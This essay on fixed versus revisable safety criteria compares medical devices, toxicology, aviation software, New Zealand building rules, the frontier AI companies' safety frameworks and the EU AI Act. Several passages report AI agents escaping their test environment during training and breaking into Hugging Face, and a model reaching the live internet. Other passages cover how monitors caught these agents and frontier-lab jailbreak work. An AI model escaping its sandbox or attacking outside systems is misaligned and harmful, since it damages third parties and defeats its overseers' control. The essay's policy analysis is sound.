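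Rogers compared each reclassified device type with similar types that were not reclassified. Suppose companies filed 8 patents a year on a device type before the change and 25 a year after it, while patents on comparable types rose from 8 to 10. The estimated effect would be 15 patents a year, because 2 of the additional 17 would probably have been filed anyway. He repeated the analysis with three different comparison groups and found no sign that the reclassified devices had been following a different trend before the change.

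Moving devices from Class III to Class II raised patent filings by at least 140 per cent from a base of about 8 a year, and by more than 300 per cent in some comparisons. Other inventors also cited the new patents more often. The number of new companies submitting devices rose by 600 per cent, from a base of one newcomer per device type every ten years. Companies with the least experience of FDA approval increased their submissions by about 850 per cent, and the most experienced by about 50 per cent, which suggests that the strict rules had protected companies that already knew how to comply with them.

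The results for safety were mixed. Rogers found no consistent change in serious incidents after devices moved from Class III to Class II, but his preferred comparison suggests a rise in hospitalisations that would matter if it were real. The FDA initiated this move for only 12 types of device, too few to rule out a moderate increase in harm. Fiedler's *Comments on "Regulating the Innovators"*, written about an earlier version of the paper, describes the same results as "mixed signs, somewhat noisy".

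After moves from Class II to Class I, by contrast, hospitalisations fell by 61 to 71 per cent. Rogers thinks the threat of lawsuits explains this. When an injured patient sued, a company could often defend itself by pointing out that its device had passed FDA review, but it lost that defence when the device moved to Class I. Large companies, which have more to lose in court, made the biggest improvements. When the FDA relaxed rules in 2015 for devices whose makers had no such defence to lose, safety did not change. So part of the lesson is that legal liability took the place of regulation, which may not happen with a small company that can go bankrupt instead of paying damages.

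Devices that had been around longer tended to become safer after reclassification, and newer ones less safe. Rogers estimates that the effect changes from harmful to beneficial at about 30 years for moves from Class III to Class II and about 63 years for moves from Class II to Class I. These ages are rough because they come from straight lines fitted to scattered data. The pattern makes sense, however, because engineers learn over time how a device fails and can write that knowledge into standards.

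Other studies support strict review for newer and riskier medical devices. *Regulating Innovation with Uncertain Quality* (Grennan and Town, 2015) compared American and European rules and concluded that the stricter US testing gave doctors and patients valuable information. In its model, US policy was about right and Europe would have benefited from more testing. *Review Times and Adverse Events for Cardiovascular Devices* (Stern, Kramer and colleagues, 2017) found that high-risk heart devices with shorter reviews were more likely to have reports of adverse events. This is only a correlation, but it is a reason not to assume that all delay is wasteful.

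For AI, Stern's finding probably carries over better than Rogers's. The developers of a looped model, like the makers of the first device in a category, don't know which evidence an assessor will accept, and an early statement of what would count could save them time. Rogers studied established devices, and he says himself that his estimates do not apply to radically new ones. He could also count hospitalisations. Harm from a general AI model may be hard to trace to the model, and regulators cannot wait for incident reports to learn whether it helps people make biological weapons. A type of medical device can stay much the same for decades, while AI companies release new models every few months. (The FDA does let makers of some medical AI get planned changes approved in advance.)

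### Judging a toxicity model against animals

Toxicology, the study of poisons, is the closest case of AI-based research encountering fixed safety tests. Its oldest computer models, called quantitative structure–activity relationships (QSARs), predict a chemical's effects from its structure. They range from simple equations to neural networks. For example, a model might learn that molecules with a certain group of atoms often damage DNA, and flag a new molecule that contains it.

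To validate such a model, toxicologists first define exactly what it predicts, such as liver damage after 28 days of exposure. They then collect chemicals with known results, keep some out of the training data, and check the model's predictions for those. They count separately how many harmful and how many harmless chemicals the model classifies correctly. They also define its applicability domain, the kinds of chemicals for which it has enough data to be reliable.

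The "known results" usually come from animals. Researchers cannot poison people to get human data, and they rarely know the exact dose in accidental exposures. Regulators have also required animal tests for decades, so they have large collections of results and know how to interpret them. Animal data is therefore a natural reference, but a new method can score worse against it for correctly predicting an effect in humans that the animal tests got wrong.

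In an example with invented figures, animal tests correctly predict the effect on humans for 70 per cent of chemicals. A new method is right for 90 per cent, and its errors are independent of those in the animal tests. The two methods agree when both are right (0.9 × 0.7 = 63 per cent of chemicals) or both are wrong (0.1 × 0.3 = 3 per cent), so they agree on 66 per cent. A third method imitates the animal tests and matches them 95 per cent of the time, differing at random.

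| Method | Agrees with animal tests | Right about humans |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect predictor of human harm | 70% | 100% |
| Better new method | 66% | 90% |
| Imitator of animal tests | 95% | 68% |

If the assessor required 80 per cent agreement with the animal tests, only the method that imitates them would pass. More animal data would not help, because even a perfect method's agreement with the tests would converge on 70 per cent. An AI model trained on animal results has the same problem, because it learns to reproduce the errors in those results.

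Animal tests have missed serious harm. FDA's *Reducing Animal Testing in Nonclinical Studies* (2026) describes TGN1412, an antibody meant to treat autoimmune diseases and leukaemia. Monkeys showed no adverse effects at doses up to 500 times the one planned for people. In 2006, six healthy volunteers received it, and within minutes their immune systems began to react so violently that several organs failed. The antibody's target works differently in monkeys. Researchers later developed tests with human blood and immune cells that can predict this reaction. Animal tests can also rule out useful drugs. The FDA's *Roadmap to Reducing Animal Testing in Preclinical Safety Studies* suggests that aspirin might never have passed them.

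The FDA also points out that over 90 per cent of drugs that appear safe in animals never get approved. This is weaker evidence against animal tests than it seems. Many of these drugs fail because they don't work, which toxicity tests aren't meant to predict, and the figure leaves out the dangerous drugs that animal tests kept from patients. It supports looking for better methods, but doesn't show that any particular replacement is better.

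### Changing the reference

Congress removed one legal obstacle in late 2022 by explicitly allowing drug companies to use evidence from cells and computer models in applications for human trials. In April 2025, the FDA published its roadmap for reducing animal tests. The agency plans to start with monoclonal antibodies, the class of drugs that includes TGN1412, and aims to make animal studies "the exception rather than the norm" within three to five years. Its announcement lists AI models of toxicity among the possible replacements.

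In its roadmap, the FDA asks companies to submit results from the new methods alongside their animal data. At first this means paying for both, so the FDA suggests rewarding them with lighter animal-testing requirements. The benefit comes later, if the drug is tested in people and the regulator can compare each method's predictions with the human results. The roadmap includes one method that has already been compared with human results. In a validation study, a liver-chip, which keeps human liver cells alive in a small device, identified 87 per cent of the drugs that had injured patients' livers. An assessor would also need to know how many harmless drugs it cleared.

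The FDA also raised the possibility of a randomised study that would assign new drugs to three or six months of animal testing, with or without AI predictions. This would be much better evidence than a list of successes, provided the agency followed the drugs long enough to find rare harms. The agency also plans to track how often new toxicities first appear in humans, which is the measure most likely to show that it has cut animal testing too much.

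A year later, the agency rated all eight of its goals as "achieved" or "exceeded". Some of these ratings are generous. For example, it counts the open database of toxicity results as achieved because the foundation exists, though the work continues. Other steps are more solid. In December 2025, the FDA issued guidance that shortens or drops the six-month primate studies for monoclonal antibodies. It also published a searchable online list of the situations in which it accepts alternatives or smaller studies, which is close to what Stern recommended for devices.

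In March 2026, the FDA published draft guidance on how it will judge new methods in general. A developer has to state the purpose for which regulators would use the method, show that it reflects human biology, document that it works reliably, and show that its results are good enough for that purpose. The FDA says this moves the burden from proving that an alternative is acceptable to meeting stated principles. None of the four requirements calls for agreement with an animal test, so the better method in the table could qualify. But the guidance is still a draft, and a reviewer who is used to animal data could still ask for it as evidence of reliability.

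Formal acceptance of individual tools has been slower. The FDA's programme for qualifying novel tools had more than 16 active submissions in early 2026. Even the best-known alternative, a liver-chip, was still in the final stages. The first AI tool the agency has qualified for drug development helps in clinical trials for a fatty-liver disease known as MASH, rather than predicting toxicity.

Many chemical regulators rely on methods agreed through the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD). Its 2004 principles describe what makes a QSAR model scientifically valid, but regulators found that a valid model can still give an unusable prediction. A model that predicts well for solvents may be unreliable for a new pesticide. The OECD's *(Q)SAR Assessment Framework*, which first appeared in 2023, therefore adds rules for judging each prediction. European Chemicals Agency slides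 on the website of ASCCT, a computational toxicology society, list four rules: the input must be correct, the substance must fall within the model's domain, the prediction must be reliable, and the outcome must suit the regulatory purpose.

The framework applies however the developer built the model, so a neural network does not have to look like an older equation. A second edition in 2024 added a reporting format for results that combine several predictions. The framework may have only a modest practical effect in Europe. According to SpecialChem, the European Chemicals Agency says the framework reflects what the agency was already doing, and the agency has kept its method of assessment. Developers benefit mainly because they can now read the criteria in advance. British advisers have also built on the framework in COM's *Guidance on the use of QSAR models to predict genotoxicity* (damage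 to DNA).

The problem with references also applies to AI safety. If assessors accept a new test for deception only when it agrees with an established benchmark, they will favour tests that share the benchmark's faults. They could instead compare both with confirmed cases of deception, where these exist. The OECD's distinction between a valid model and a valid prediction applies too, since a chatbot that does well on a medical benchmark may still be unreliable on an unusual question.

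Toxicologists have important advantages, though. A chemical that damages the liver today will damage it next year, and its effects are the same whether or not it is being tested. Toxicologists can eventually check predictions about drugs against what happens to patients. A QSAR model also makes only one kind of prediction about one kind of substance, while nobody can define a comparable range for the questions people ask a general AI model.

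### Aircraft software and the missing requirements

The mismatch between neural networks and the evidence regulators accept is more basic in aviation. Most aircraft software developers follow DO-178C, a standard from 2011. They write down what the system must do, break this into detailed requirements, and trace each requirement to the code that implements it and the tests that check it. They must also account for any code that serves no requirement. Testing is more thorough where a failure would be more dangerous. For the most critical software, tests must show that each condition in a decision can change the outcome by itself.

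Regulators have good reason to ask for all this, because testing alone is impractical. A failure that could destroy an aircraft should happen less than about once in a billion flight hours. To demonstrate that with 95 per cent confidence, a company would need about three billion hours of testing without such a failure, which would take one thousand aircraft flying day and night more than 340 years. Aviation therefore relies heavily on how carefully engineers built and checked the software.

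Suppose a company trains a neural network to find the runway in a camera image. The program that runs the network mostly multiplies, adds and compares numbers, and a few images may exercise every line of it. The company could therefore report complete code coverage even for a bad network, while knowing almost nothing about how it behaves in fog. The network's behaviour depends on millions of learned numbers, and no engineer can say which requirement any one of them fulfils. The detailed description of a runway is in the training images, but the standard does not require anyone to look for it there, so a very good network could fail for lack of traceability.

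DO-178C is formally less rigid than this suggests, because regulators accept it as one means of compliance and allow others. But until recently, nobody had written down an alternative that suited machine learning, so a company would have had to invent one and persuade the regulator to accept it, much like Stern's pioneers.

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) set out its approach, called "learning assurance", in a concept paper in 2021 and expanded it in March 2024. The developer first defines the operational design domain, which is the set of conditions the system will work in, such as the types of runway, the weather and the angle of approach. The developer must then show that the training data covers those conditions, and test the network on separate data. The network is tested again after it is converted to run on the aircraft's computer, because the conversion can change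 the results. The data thus partly replaces the detailed requirements used for ordinary software.

In November 2025, EASA opened consultation on its first formal regulatory proposal for trustworthy AI, partly to align aviation with the EU AI Act. The proposal covers systems that assist people or work with them under human oversight, and leaves more autonomous ones for later. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) published a roadmap in 2024 that favours small steps, starting with low-risk uses. It separates "learned" AI, which stays fixed after training, from "learning" AI, which continues to change in use and is poorly suited to ordinary certification. The roadmap does not set approval criteria. Since 2019, an industry committee with American and European members has been working on a joint standard for certifying machine learning.

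A group that included people from the FAA, NASA and industry proposed a more open alternative, which judges any aircraft system by three "overarching properties". The developers must have defined the right behaviour, the system must behave as defined, and any part that the definition does not require must do no unacceptable harm. Developers could argue for these properties with whatever evidence suits the technology, as in a safety case. The assessor must then judge the argument, which takes more skill than checking a trace from requirement to code.

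For small neural networks, engineers can sometimes get stronger evidence than testing provides. In 2017, Guy Katz and colleagues at Stanford published Reluplex, a tool that can prove statements about every input in a given range. They applied it to 45 networks, each with 300 artificial neurons, from a prototype system that keeps drones from colliding. They proved, for example, that a network advises a strong right turn whenever another aircraft is near and approaching from the left. Some of the proofs took hours, even for networks this small, and today's large language models have billions of parameters.

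Engineers can also add a conventional check on the network's output. Suppose the runway finder is wrong in one landing in 1,000, and a separate check against satellite positioning misses one in 10,000 of those errors. Both would then fail together in one landing in 10 million, or more often if a common cause, such as a mistake in the airport map, could affect both. The check works because an independent instrument can locate the runway. Developers of general AI models can similarly have a separate monitor watch an agent's actions, but many tasks have no comparable independent reference for the monitor to use.

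EASA's requirements for separate test data and a second test after conversion carry over easily to general models, but its requirement for an operational design domain does not. An aircraft maker can list the runways and weather in which its system will work, and tell pilots to switch it off elsewhere. The maker of a general model sells it for uses the maker has not anticipated. Aviation also bases its list of hazards on decades of accident investigations, and old hazards such as flying into a mountain are still as dangerous as they were in 1960. Some of the hazards of AI agents are only a few months old. For example, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during an evaluation, and few people would have expected an accident to happen at that stage.

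## What are fixed criteria good for?

New hazards like this are a reason to revise safety criteria quickly, but criteria that are easy to revise are also easy to weaken. People can forget the advantages of fixed criteria when a promising method fails a badly chosen test.

One advantage of fixed criteria is that results stay comparable. Suppose a hospital's software flags 90 per cent of diseased scans this year, and an updated version flags 94 per cent next year. If the hospital tested both versions on the same secret set of scans, the software has probably improved. If it tested the update on a new set, the higher score may only mean that the new scans are easier, and the hospital would have to run the old software on them to find out.

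Fixed criteria are also easier to enforce. An inspector can calculate whether a triage tool reaches the required sensitivity, and a judge can check the calculation. If a rule only requires "adequate" safeguards, a company and a regulator can argue for years about what "adequate" means. AI companies see the appeal too, at least for rules that also bind their competitors. Business Today's *OpenAI warns of autonomous AI risks* reports that OpenAI called for international standards in September 2026, partly to provide "agreed-upon baselines for the rigor of technical safeguards".

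Fixed criteria help small companies, which can follow a published test without hiring experts to design their own safety argument. Similarly, Stern's study of medical devices found that later entrants got approval faster once the FDA had published guidance. But the benefit disappears if the test costs too much. Rogers found that many more newcomers entered the market after the FDA moved devices out of its strictest class.

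### Deciding before the result is known

A company can also commit to a fixed criterion before it knows the result. Once a model is finished, the downside of delay is obvious, because customers are waiting and a competitor may be about to release something similar. The harm the model might do is uncertain and would mostly fall on other people. Managers in that position can sincerely persuade themselves that a failed test was a bad test.

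Suppose an unsafe model has a 10 per cent chance of passing each of five reasonable tests. If a company picks one test in advance, the model's chance of passing is 10 per cent. If the company runs all five and then decides that whichever one the model passed was the most relevant, the chance rises to 41 per cent (1 − 0.9^5). This assumes that the tests' errors are independent. Real tests probably share some weaknesses, so the increase would be smaller.

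A company's promise to keep its safety criteria fixed is only as strong as whatever stops the company from changing them. A company that writes its own safety policy is also responsible for enforcing it, so the promise mostly depends on the embarrassment of breaking it and on employees who would object.

Fixed criteria also offer some protection against bad arguments about innovation. A criterion that blocks a sound method needs changing, but a company that simply wants weaker rules will also appeal to innovation. Asking for details helps to distinguish the two cases. The developer of a safe-completion model can name the method, the requirement that blocks it and the evidence that could replace that requirement. A company that wants weaker rules but offers no other evidence is asking the public to accept more risk.

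### Outdated or inconvenient?

When a company changes its own criterion, it will usually call the old one outdated. That may be true, but the old criterion may also have been inconvenient for the company.

The best evidence on whether a safety criterion is outdated comes from cases where the outcome is known. If the old criterion missed a real accident that the new one would have caught, the old one was outdated. A company that drops a faulty test without finding another way to measure the same danger probably had a motive other than the test's faults.

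The timing of a change and its effect on the company's work are weaker clues to whether it is justified. A change looks suspicious if it comes just before a model would have failed, and more credible if it makes the company's work slower or more expensive. Neither clue is conclusive, because a criterion can genuinely be too strict, and a company may only discover this when a model gets close to it. A company could make its changes easier to judge by stating in advance what evidence would lead it to revise a criterion.

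### Anthropic drops its pledge to pause

Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy, the first safety framework of its kind, in September 2023. The policy required the company to introduce a stricter set of safeguards if a model reached a certain capability, such as helping people make biological weapons. Anthropic called these sets AI Safety Levels, described levels 2 and 3 in detail, and left level 4 and above largely undefined.

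*Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a blog post by Williams and Freund for the research organisation GovAI, quotes Anthropic's description of its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) as a "public commitment not to train or deploy" dangerous models without adequate safeguards. Many readers took this as a promise to pause if necessary. But the first version of the policy let Anthropic loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", and the second extended this to cases where a competitor was about to pass one of the thresholds without equivalent safeguards.

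Holden Karnofsky, who led the 2026 rewrite of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, believes that without the old policy the company would not have made its models so resistant to jailbreaks (prompts that get round safeguards) on chemical and biological weapons. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (Karnofsky, 2026) describes how the old policy got busy people in many departments to work on the same goal. Karnofsky works for Anthropic, but he also wanted to replace the old policy, so he had little reason to exaggerate its success.

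Anthropic had already loosened some details. According to its version log (Anthropic, 2026), the company finished a round of evaluations in 2024 three days after its three-month deadline. It said the delay had improved the evaluations, and it extended the interval to six months. Better evaluations are a good reason for a three-day delay, but a weaker reason to double the interval.

In May 2025, the same month it activated the level 3 safeguards, Anthropic narrowed the level 3 security standard so that it no longer covered theft by sophisticated insiders. Karnofsky recalls that people had disagreed about whether the standard covered such insiders, and thinks that stopping them would have been unrealistic in the time available. That may explain why Anthropic could not meet the stricter reading, but insiders had not become less dangerous, so the requirement looks inconvenient rather than outdated.

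Anthropic made much larger changes in version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026. It dropped the language that implied a pause. It kept its level 3 protections, but moved its plans for preventing state-backed theft of model weights (the learned values that make up a model) into a list of recommendations for the whole industry. In return, it promised to publish a Frontier Safety Roadmap of non-binding goals, and a Risk Report every three to six months.

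Anthropic (2026) reports that its models now pass most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it can no longer use those tests to argue that the risk is low. But passing them doesn't show that the risk is high either. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial to find out more, but the results were ambiguous. Such studies take so long that more powerful models are available by the time they finish.

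This is good evidence that the tests were outdated, but it supports finding better tests rather than removing the consequence of failing them. Anthropic's other reasons do address the consequence. It argues that if it paused alone, less careful competitors could take the lead. It also cites a report by RAND, a research institute, which describes security against the most capable states as "currently not possible".

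Neither problem was new in 2026. Karnofsky says he had realised before then that strong regulation was unlikely, and that he doesn't think unilateral commitments like the pledge were ever a good idea. Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Measurement Challenges in AI Catastrophic Risk Governance and Safety Frameworks*, had already criticised the first version for setting numerical thresholds without rigorous justification, and for not holding anyone accountable if the company wrongly classed a model as low-risk. But she proposed improving the frameworks and building them into regulation, which would have made companies' commitments firmer.

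The change to the threshold for automated AI research is harder to defend. Under the old policy, once a model could fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher at Anthropic, the company had to explain how it had dealt with the risks of misaligned models. On 10 February 2026, Anthropic decided that Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached this point, but admitted that ruling it out was getting harder and more subjective. Two weeks later, version 3.0 of the policy removed the threshold and kept only a higher one, for a model that could compress two years of AI progress into one. The timing and the move to a higher threshold both suggest that Anthropic made the change because the old threshold had become inconvenient. In its defence, Anthropic had published a report on the risk of sabotage by Opus 4.6, which covered part of the same danger.

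Karnofsky's best argument is that the pledge was distorting the measurements. If Anthropic declared that a model had crossed one of the higher thresholds, it would have to pause or slow down, which would badly hurt the company. He felt "an enormous amount of pressure" to conclude that models lacked the relevant capabilities, although he doesn't think the company made any unreasonable decisions. This is a serious problem for any commitment where the company that takes the measurements would be hurt by a bad result, but it is also a reason to have somebody else take the measurements.

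Williams and Freund worry that Anthropic is now more likely to release models that pose unacceptable risks, and that other companies will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own policies. They also point out that Anthropic still sets its own goals and judges its own progress. They came to see the update more favourably because they had already doubted that Anthropic would pause, and they preferred an honest policy to a promise the company would break.

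The new goals may still motivate people. Karnofsky argues that targets work best when they are ambitious but achievable. In February 2026, Anthropic set itself the goal of building an internal system that could find jailbreaks at least as well as its entire bug bounty programme, which pays outsiders to report them. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) records that the company finished on 6 October, almost three months early. But Anthropic chose the goal and judged the result, so this is limited evidence that softer commitments work.

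On 30 November, nine months after dropping the pledge, Anthropic announced that it had nonetheless delayed training its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* (Mathur) reports that no incident had prompted the decision. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company's shares rose by about 7 per cent when the market opened, so investors don't always punish caution.

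But nobody outside Anthropic could have insisted on the delay or decided how long it should last. In the same announcement, Anthropic's chief executive proposed that companies wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much more powerful model to help develop the next one, but Anthropic will try waiting 14 days. The difference suggests how much competition can shorten a voluntary safeguard, even at a company that thinks a longer one is right. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) calls for legislation that would apply to everyone.

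### OpenAI's Preparedness Framework

OpenAI also dropped a requirement from its equivalent policy, the Preparedness Framework, in an April 2025 revision. Fortune's *OpenAI updated its safety framework* (2025) reports that the company stopped treating mass manipulation as a critical risk. To show that the old category was outdated, OpenAI would need evidence that AI adds little to existing propaganda, or that other safeguards address the risk. The decision may have been correct, but a company that stops testing for a risk is less likely to find out if it was wrong.

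*OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critical review of the revision, found the new structure more sensible and welcomed its attention to misaligned models used inside the company. Its main complaint was that OpenAI did not state how sure it had to be that its safeguards worked, which made the framework a weak commitment. Without a stated level of assurance, a company can change its tests freely without technically lowering its standard.

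The framework did contain one firm commitment. According to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026), it required OpenAI to pause development if a model reached the "Critical" threshold, so that it could work out further safeguards. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI concluded that Astra might have reached this threshold for cyber capabilities. Eleven days later, it announced that it had stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, and that its largest planned training run was still on hold.

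In February, Karnofsky had written that he did not believe any leading AI company would slow down significantly because of this kind of policy. A two-week delay may not be significant, and the Hugging Face attack in July would probably have caused some delay by itself. Still, the episode is some evidence that a threshold chosen in advance can influence a company even when respecting it means a delay.

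The attack also exposed an outdated rule. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) says the company had focused its monitoring on models in internal use and on its most advanced training runs, which it considered the riskiest. It did not monitor every run in which a model could use tools. The Next Web's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* reports that the escaped model was never monitored.

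OpenAI now monitors all reinforcement learning and evaluations with tools for models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. It estimates that this monitoring uses about 20 per cent as much computing power as running the monitored models. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* reports that when the company replayed the recorded attack, the new system raised an alert about 30 minutes after the agents escaped their test environment and more than 30 hours before they broke into Hugging Face.

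Engineers who already know how an attack happened can design a system to catch it, so the replay alone is weak evidence about future attacks. Better evidence came in September, when a model reached the live internet during training and the new system flagged it within 15 minutes. The new rule covers the same danger as the old one, works on a case that the old one missed, and costs OpenAI a lot of money. Of these revisions, this one most plausibly replaced an outdated criterion.

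OpenAI has since gone beyond monitoring. Its *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) describes new safety cases and a safety review that a model must pass before each new stage, from research to internal use to release. These give the company more freedom to choose the form of its evidence, so a lot depends on how carefully the reviewers read it.

### New Zealand's leaky buildings

New Zealand's building reform shows the risk of loosening rules without making sure that somebody checks the results. On 1 January 1993, a performance-based code replaced the country's prescriptive building rules. Layton's *Regulating the Building Industry* explains that the government hoped to improve the economy through more innovation and efficiency in building.

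The new code required a building to keep out water, for example, but let the builder choose how. Builders could follow an officially accepted design or persuade the local authority that an "alternative solution" would meet the code. Over the following years, water got into the walls of many new homes and rotted their timber frames. *Weathertight buildings* (Zuccollo and Hensen, 2012) cites an estimate of NZ$11.3 billion for the financial liability. Another estimate was NZ$33 billion, or 18 per cent of the country's annual GDP, assuming that 110,000 homes would each cost NZ$300,000 to repair or replace.

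The code never allowed leaky homes, so the required result had stayed in place on paper. The main weakness was in the checking. Zuccollo, Hensen and Yeabsley (2013), in *Weathertight Buildings and Performance Based Regulation*, point out that local authorities applied the code separately, with little feedback about how earlier decisions had turned out. Suppose that 70 authorities each approve 50 homes a year with a new type of wall, and the leaks take four years to show. By the time anyone notices, builders have put up 14,000 faulty homes. (These figures are invented.)

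The government also expected too much of other protections. Insurers and courts can discourage bad building if they can tell which methods are risky and make the right people pay, but they struggled to do so here. Zuccollo and colleagues distinguish risk, which people can estimate from experience, from uncertainty, which they lack the experience to estimate. The new walls involved both, and the system had no good process for handling the uncertainty.

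The political scientist Peter May analysed the case in 2003 and blamed a failure of accountability. The reform gave builders and inspectors more discretion but did too little to make anyone answer for the results. In *Regulatory regimes and accountability* (2007), May found similar shortfalls in fire safety, food safety and nuclear power, and warned that they could lead to subtle forms of regulatory capture, in which officials start to serve the industry they regulate.

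An official judging a safety case for a new AI model is in much the same position as a council inspector assessing an unfamiliar type of wall. If the official lacks the expertise to challenge the argument and never hears how earlier models behaved, a prescriptive test may be safer, even if it rejects some good methods. New Zealand's experience with performance-based building rules doesn't show that such rules always fail, but a government that adopts them should pay for competent checking first, and that expense may reduce the savings from a more flexible code.

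### When a fixed test stops working

Fixed criteria protect people only while they measure the danger. Suppose a fixed test catches 90 per cent of unsafe systems in its first year and loses 15 percentage points a year as technology changes. A panel of experts who can change its test at any time, but sometimes give in to pressure, catches 70 per cent every year. (These figures are invented.) The fixed test catches more than the panel in the first two years. In the third year it catches only 60 per cent, and people who still trust it may be less careful than if they had no test.

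The harm from an outdated test also depends on how it fails. When Anthropic's models began to pass the quick biology tests, the company could no longer rule out danger, so it added safeguards. The tests were no longer informative, but their failure led to more caution. OpenAI could follow its old monitoring rule perfectly while an unmonitored evaluation went wrong, so nothing warned the company that the rule was inadequate. A refusal test whose prompts have leaked is just as misleading, since the scores stay high. Criteria that can fail unnoticed need the most frequent checks.

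The case for fixed criteria is therefore much stronger for some parts of a standard than for others:

- The level of safety should stay fixed. The makers of an aircraft with a neural network should have to meet the same limit on catastrophic failures as everyone else, because passengers are no safer for knowing that the software is new. If a government wants to accept more risk, it should say so openly and not hide the decision in a change of test.
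- The burden of proof should stay with the developer, who knows the system best and profits from its release. If regulators had to prove that each new method was dangerous, the least understood methods would be the easiest to approve.
- The test may change, because it is only a way of finding out whether a system reaches the required level.
- The technique may vary too, because patients need the software to find their tumours and have no stake in how it does so.

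## How can a method that fits no existing test be judged?

A hospital needs evidence that software finds tumours, even if patients may not care how it does so. Suppose the developer of the scan reader adds a new safeguard that refers unfamiliar-looking scans to a doctor instead of giving a verdict. The calibration rule sketched earlier doesn't fit this safeguard, and a rule that requires a verdict on every scan would count each referral as a failure.

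The developer could try to prove that the software is at least as safe as software that passes the accepted test. The developer could also write a safety case, which argues from the evidence that the software is safe enough for this hospital, or ask a regulator to supervise a limited trial in a regulatory sandbox.

### Proving that a method is equally safe

Equivalence clauses let a developer use an unlisted method if the developer shows that it is at least as safe as a listed one. Article 41 of the EU AI Act contains such a clause. If suitable standards are missing, the European Commission can write "common specifications", and a provider that departs from them must justify that its solution meets the legal requirements at least as well.

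It is surprisingly hard to prove that a new safeguard is as good as an accepted one. Suppose the accepted safeguard for a chatbot lets through 2 per cent of attacks, and an assessor tries 1,000 attacks on a new one. To have at most a 5 per cent chance of passing a safeguard that is no better than the old one, the assessor can allow only 12 successful attacks. A new safeguard exactly as good as the old one would let through about 20, and would pass only about 4 per cent of the time. One that lets through half as many attacks as the old one would pass about 79 per cent of the time.

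A rule that accepts "equal" methods therefore needs a margin. Drug regulators often use a margin when a company compares a new medicine with an existing one, and they want it set before the trial. If the assessor only had to rule out a failure rate of 3 per cent, up to 20 successful attacks would be acceptable, and the equally good safeguard would pass about 56 per cent of the time. But a slightly worse one that let 2.5 per cent of attacks through would pass nearly one time in five. Testing with more attacks would reduce both errors but cost more.

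The comparison also depends on both safeguards facing the same attacks and on those attacks resembling real ones. Attackers have had years to practise on the old safeguard but not on the new one, so early results may make the new one look stronger than it is.

### What the European code allows

The safety chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, published in July 2025, briefly addresses equivalence in recital (f), one of the introductory paragraphs that explain the text's purpose. Under this recital, if companies can demonstrate "equal or superior safety or security outcomes through alternative means" that are also more efficient, these innovations "should be recognised as advancing the state of the art" and merit consideration for wider adoption.

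The recital sets no procedure for recognising an advance, so it is unclear who decides, how much evidence is enough and how long a decision may take. Even so, a company whose new evaluation counts as an advance on the state of the art has a good argument that it meets the code's requirement for state-of-the-art evaluations. The glossary also helps, because its definition of "appropriate" measures includes innovative ones that go beyond the state of the art.

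Recital (a), by contrast, could discourage simpler methods. Under it, companies will often have to adopt at least the state of the art, unless they can "conclusively" rule out systemic risk with something less advanced. Say a company replaces an elaborate system for monitoring its agents with a simple one that cuts them off from the internet, and the agents do no more harm than before. The simple system might count as progress under recital (f), but an official might call it less advanced under recital (a) and ask for conclusive proof, which hardly anyone in AI safety can supply. Under the code, readers should interpret its measures in light of their purpose, which favours counting the simple system as progress, but a cautious company might keep the elaborate one anyway.

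Measure 6.2 is the code's one equivalence clause that works in practice. It lets companies replace many of the listed security measures with their own without applying for permission. A company explains in its report on the model how the alternative meets the objective of the listed measure. It normally gives the report to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces these rules, by the time the model goes on sale. This is fast, but officials may discover a bad substitute only when customers are already using the model.

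Companies that sign the code must keep a written justification for any other novel method they rely on, and show it to the AI Office on request.

### "Alternative adequate means"

Article 55 of the EU AI Act requires providers of models with systemic risk to evaluate them, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and keep the models secure. A provider that follows neither an approved code nor a harmonised standard must demonstrate "alternative adequate means of compliance", which the Commission then assesses. Meta hasn't signed the code, so it must do this for any such model it offers in the EU. xAI signed only the code's safety chapter, so it must do the equivalent for its transparency and copyright duties.

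The Act prescribes no form, deadline or list of evidence for this. In guidelines from July 2025, the Commission suggested a gap analysis, in which a company compares its own measures with those in the code. It also warned that companies that do not adhere to the code may receive more requests for information. A gap analysis gives officials a familiar document, but it judges a method against the code even when the code does not fit that method. Companies that adhere to the code do something similar. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026) explains how the company's existing practices match the code and a Californian law.

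If the Commission isn't convinced, the AI Office can request documents, run its own evaluations, demand corrections and fine the company, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). Fines can reach 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The evaluation unit had 36 staff just before these powers began in August 2026, according to Stan's *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (2026). That is a small group to judge unfamiliar methods from the world's largest AI companies alongside its routine work.

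### The dispute over the drafts

Independent experts, including Yoshua Bengio and Marietje Schaake, chaired the groups that wrote the code. Industry respondents called the third draft, from March 2025, too prescriptive. Civil society groups criticized it as too weak, partly because it made assessing some risks to fundamental rights optional. Both complaints could be right, because a document can prescribe methods in detail and still set too low a standard for results.

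The final text partly addresses the industry complaint through recital (f), the substitution clause for security and the broad definition of "appropriate". It did not satisfy Meta, which said the code contained measures that went far beyond the Act.

### What has happened since August 2026

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information within a month of getting its powers. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates them to 24 August, and Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* to 29 August, a Saturday. Mondaq describes two sets of requests. One covered safety, security, outside evaluations and monitoring after release, and reportedly went to the developers of some of the most advanced models. The other went to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training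 data.

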